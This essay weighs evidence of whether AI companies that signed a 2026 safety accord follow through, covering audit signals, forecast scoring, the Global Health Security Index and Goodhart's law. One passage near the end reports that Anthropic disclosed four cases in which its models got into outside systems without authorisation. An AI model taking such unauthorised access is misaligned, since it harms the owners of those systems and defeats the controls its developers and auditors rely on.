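President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an AI safety accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of control for companies with frontier models. First, the company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't break into other people's systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives all their reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

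The accord is voluntary and created no new legal requirements, so webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) overstates its force in reporting that it "mandates" the four layers. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes the accord as deliberately light-touch and notes that Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start".

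The accord also gave no dates. The White House announced deadlines on 3 December, after its AI task force had met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five steps. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. The meeting is the weakest commitment of the five, because the companies only "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

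### Defining success

Checking only whether the companies meet these dates would set a low bar, because all five promises concern inputs: staff, a contract, two documents and a meeting. A company could deliver them all on time and still train a model that breaks into somebody's computers. And as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A more demanding definition might require that by 30 September 2027, a year after the signing, an outside auditor has tested the company's controls on at least one leading model, the board committee has received the report, and the company has fixed every serious problem or publicly explained why it hasn't. This is much closer to the accord's purpose, and it makes the five dated promises leading indicators of a more important outcome. It still wouldn't show that the models are safer, since the auditor might test for the wrong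 dangers.

The definition also has to cover companies that never reveal whether the audit took place. Counting silence as failure was unfair for the older White House commitments, most of which included no promise to publish anything. It is easier to defend here because a secret audit can't serve the accord's stated purpose, which webindia123 paraphrases as giving customers and the public confidence in the technology.

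### Which signals survive

Many candidate indicators can be ruled out quickly. All six companies signed the accord and met the task force, so neither fact can distinguish between them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but attending a meeting takes almost no effort. The internal team's budget would be very informative, but companies rarely publish such figures. The auditor's first report would be better still, but it may not appear until mid-2027, only a few months before the result is due.

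That leaves the five dated promises, and how useful each is as an indicator depends on what the company was already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably meet the auditor deadline by renaming their existing arrangements with outside evaluators, and OpenAI's foundation already had a board committee for safety and security. A new auditor at Nvidia, or at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, would be a bigger change and so better evidence that the accord had made a difference.

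The observer should then decide what to look for before the announcements come out. Otherwise, they may count a vague blog post on 31 December as a success or a failure depending on how trustworthy the company seems.

| Promise and date | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, 31 December | The company names the head, gives the number of full-time staff and publishes a rule that lets the head delay a release | The company names a head but not the team's size or powers | "We have a dedicated safety team" |
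| External auditor, 31 December | The auditor publishes its scope, its access and its right to report bad findings | The company names the auditor but not the scope | "We have engaged a leading independent firm" |
| Roadmap, 31 December | Each step has a date and a product that outsiders can check | The steps have dates but nothing to check | A list of principles, or of controls the company already had |
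| Minimum standards, 31 January | The company publishes test thresholds and what happens when a model fails them | The company publishes a summary without thresholds | "Our standards are in place" |
| Board review, 31 January | The committee publishes at least one problem and a date for fixing it | The company confirms the members and the date of the meeting | "Our board takes safety very seriously" |

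A fixed grace period also helps, because companies may well publish late over the holidays. The observer might accept anything that appears by 15 January for the December promises and by 15 February for the January ones. For the board review, the observer should ignore the words "will aim to" and record a missed date if the committee hasn't met. Otherwise a company whose committee first meets in May could say it kept its promise because it had aimed for January.

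The auditor needs the closest scrutiny. The accord specifies none of the important contract terms discussed earlier, such as access and the right to publish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

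One of her examples is a firm that helps design a company's controls and then assesses them. The December timetable makes this more likely, because the companies hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards. An auditor could easily spend January helping to write the standards it will later check. An observer should therefore look for a statement that the auditor had no part in writing the standards, and downgrade the evidence from strong to weak if there isn't one.

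Timing affects the value of all five signals. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for its work. That window closes around 12 February, less than two weeks after the last deadline, and until then the companies have an unusually good reason to look cooperative. A second board review in April, when fewer people are watching, would therefore be better evidence than the one in January.

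### Combining the signals

Suppose an observer gives one of the companies an even chance of meeting the one-year definition. Suppose also that strong evidence about its auditor has a likelihood ratio of 6, meaning it is six times as common among companies that follow through as among those that don't, and that a strong roadmap has a ratio of 2. If the company produces both, the observer can multiply the ratios to get odds of 12 to 1, a probability of 92%.

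Multiplying is only correct if the signals are independent both among companies that follow through and among those that don't. In each group, companies with a good audit contract must be no more likely than the others to publish a strong roadmap. That could easily be false. The roadmap might look strong only because it describes the audit the company has just commissioned. In that case it adds no evidence beyond the audit contract, so the odds stay at 6 to 1 and the probability is 86%.

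Most real pairs of signals are somewhere in between. To combine them correctly, the observer has to estimate how often the roadmap appears among companies that already have a good audit contract. If, among these companies, 80% of those that follow through and 64% of those that don't publish a strong roadmap, the roadmap's ratio is 1.25 instead of 2. The combined odds are then 7.5 to 1, or a probability of 88%.

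The difference between 86% and 92% is small, but the error grows with each added signal. Five signals with a ratio of 2 each would raise even odds to 32 to 1, or 97%, if they were independent. If all five reflected only a good press office, the odds should be 2 to 1, or 67%. This is a real danger with the accord, because a company can announce its team, auditor and roadmap in a single blog post. A crude but useful safeguard is to group the signals by who produced them and count only the strongest in each group. The company's blog post would then count once, and a statement by the auditor would count separately.

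All these ratios are assumptions, so it helps to try others. With ratios of 3 and 1.5, two independent signals give 82%. The base rate matters at least as much. With a base rate of 20%, the original ratios of 6 and 2 give 75% if the signals are independent and 60% if the roadmap repeats the auditor evidence. Reporting "between 60% and 92%, depending on the assumptions" is more honest than reporting 86%.

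### Scoring the forecasts

One company's result can't prove a forecast of 86% wrong, because such a forecast implies about one failure in seven. The observer therefore needs many forecasts and a rule for scoring them. The most common rule is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the company followed through and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 86% scores 0.02 if the company follows through and 0.74 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

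An observer who forecasts whether six companies will each keep five promises can score all 30 forecasts by the middle of February. Suppose the observer gave 90% to 22 of the promises, of which the companies kept 20, and 50% to the other eight, of which they kept four. The observer would score 0.13. Someone who ignored the signals and said 80% every time, matching the 24 of 30 promises kept, would score 0.16, which is a fairer comparison than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. The signals improved the score by only 0.03, and with 30 forecasts a difference that small could easily be luck.

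Even 30 overstates the number of independent forecasts. If the White House loses interest in January, all six companies may let the standards slip at the same time, and a forecaster who expected this would score well on twelve promises because of one good guess. The scores for the one-year definition will matter more, but there will be only six of them, in the autumn of 2027.

Whoever judges the results shouldn't have seen the forecasts, for the same reason that assessors shouldn't look at the signals.

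### How many cases a test needs

Forecast scores show whether the whole set of indicators works. Testing a single indicator takes far more cases than the AI field currently has. Suppose that, of 20 old commitments, ten were implemented and ten were not, and a certain signal appeared in six of the implemented cases and two of the others. The likelihood ratio is 3, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 11. If a commitment had even odds of being implemented before the signal was seen, its chance afterward could be anywhere from about 44% to 92%.

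With ten times as many cases and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 2.0 and 4.6, and an observer could be confident that the signal was informative.

Searching old cases for promising signals makes the problem worse. Suppose a useless signal appears in 40% of commitments whether or not anyone carries them out. In a sample of ten implemented and ten paper cases, it has about a 6% chance of showing a ratio of 3 or more by luck. Someone who tries 20 independent signals like this has about a 70% chance of finding at least one that reaches that ratio. Any signal found this way needs a second test on commitments not used in the search, and the accord could provide some of them.

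### An index that met a pandemic

Expert judgement can fill the gap while data are scarce, but it can also go badly wrong. The Global Health Security Index came out in late 2019, at almost the same time as Covid-19 began to spread. In it, two American organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks of disease. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries had developed the framework, which contained 85 sub-indicators. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

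*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared the index with how 36 mostly rich countries had done by 15 May 2020. The paper ranked each country on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, and averaged the four ranks. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the index, came first. The United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th, and the Netherlands, third on the index, came last. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, so the countries that the index rated as better prepared tended to do worse.

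Some of the data were poor. New Zealand's recovery rate was an impossible 124%, and four countries had rates below 0.5%, probably because they hardly recorded recoveries. Three of them were in the bottom four of the final ranking. But these flaws don't explain the result, because ranking the same countries by deaths alone gives a correlation of about −0.40.

Other early studies were also unfavourable. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that the index was not correlated with deaths or with how quickly countries detected the disease. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the index failed its first real test in most published assessments.

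Later work was more favorable to the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom at several dates. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher scores went with lower death rates, as the index's makers would have hoped. The virus had reached some countries much later than others, so early death rates partly reflected which countries were hit first.

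Countries also differed in the share of their Covid deaths they reported. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that share at about 75% in high-income countries and 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. If a country in each group had 1,000 Covid deaths, they could therefore report 750 and 90, and the one with the better health system would look far worse. After adjustment for underreporting and age, each 10% increase in the index was associated with about 16% fewer deaths in the first 100 days.

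That finding deserves some caution. It relies on modelled estimates of deaths, and because it mainly uses the 2021 edition of the index, it isn't quite a test of a forecast made in 2019. One of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped make the index. And undercounting probably explains less of the result in Abbey and colleagues' study, because most of their 36 countries were rich and counted deaths fairly well. The index was a bad guide to the first few months but may have been a reasonable guide to the longer run.

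Either way, governments that trusted the 2019 ranking had no evidence that it predicted anything. There is also no such evidence today for a tracker that scores AI companies on their teams, audits and board committees. The index also measured capacity, which a government can have and fail to use, just as a safety team may be able to delay a release but never do so.

Undercounting is also a problem for AI incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got into outside systems without authorisation. A company that never checked its logs would have no such cases to disclose, so judging the accord by the number of reported incidents would penalise the companies with the best monitoring. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force has told AI companies to report incidents. That would help if they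 all used the same definition of an incident and somebody checked for missing reports. Until then, a rise in reported incidents during 2027 could mean that the accord is working.

### Goodhart's law

An indicator can stop working once people rely on it. This is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to collapse when governments use them for control.

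The likelihood ratio shows how much an indicator can weaken once companies are rewarded for meeting it. In a hypothetical case, 60% of the companies that follow through on a commitment publish their auditor's terms, as do 10% of those that don't, so the ratio is 6. A well-known tracker then starts to award points for publishing the terms. Within a year, 90% of the first group and 45% of the second publish them, and the ratio falls to 2. Published terms used to raise a 50% chance that a company was following through to 86%, but now they raise it only to 67%, although the documents look the same as before.

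Indicators can also distort the behavior of companies that mean well. If the tracker counts audits, such a company may commission four narrow ones instead of the one thorough audit it had planned, which would raise its score but subject its models to less scrutiny.

This conflicts with the advice to fix thresholds in advance. If an observer publishes the table of strong and weak evidence before the deadlines, every company can use it as a list of things to produce. Keeping the table private would prevent this, but then nobody else could be sure that the observer hadn't changed it afterwards. The observer could give a dated copy to someone trustworthy and publish it after the deadlines. Alternatively, the observer could publish the definition of success, since success is hard to fake, and keep the list of signals private.

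Random checks make faking harder. Suppose a company tests 15 of its 20 model releases in a year and skips the other five. If it knows in advance which four releases the auditor will examine, it can make sure to test those four. If the auditor picks four at random, there is a 72% chance that at least one was skipped. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, random re-measurement was part of the system that made auditors more honest. Desai mentions a new certification for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. This is better than a single test, but retests at unannounced times would reveal more because a company can prepare for a fixed date.

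Changing the measures from time to time also helps, because a company can't make itself look better on measures it doesn't know will be used. One year the observer might examine how the head of the safety team can delay a release, and the next year how quickly the company fixed the problems an auditor found. Scores from different years then become hard to compare, so keeping about half of the measures constant is a reasonable compromise. This also avoids penalising a small company that had no warning of what it would have to document.

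The most reliable defence is to use sources that the company doesn't control. Former employees can report on the internal team, and the auditor can give its own account of what it was and wasn't allowed to see, though an auditor that hopes for another contract isn't fully independent. An organisation whose systems a model has entered can report the incident whether or not the developer does. Company filings are a weaker source because the company writes them, but a false statement in one can lead to a lawsuit. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are publicly traded, so they have to describe their main board committees to shareholders every year. If one of them announces that an independent committee has reviewed its compliance with the accord, but its next annual filing doesn't list a committee with that responsibility, the observer should ask who did the review.
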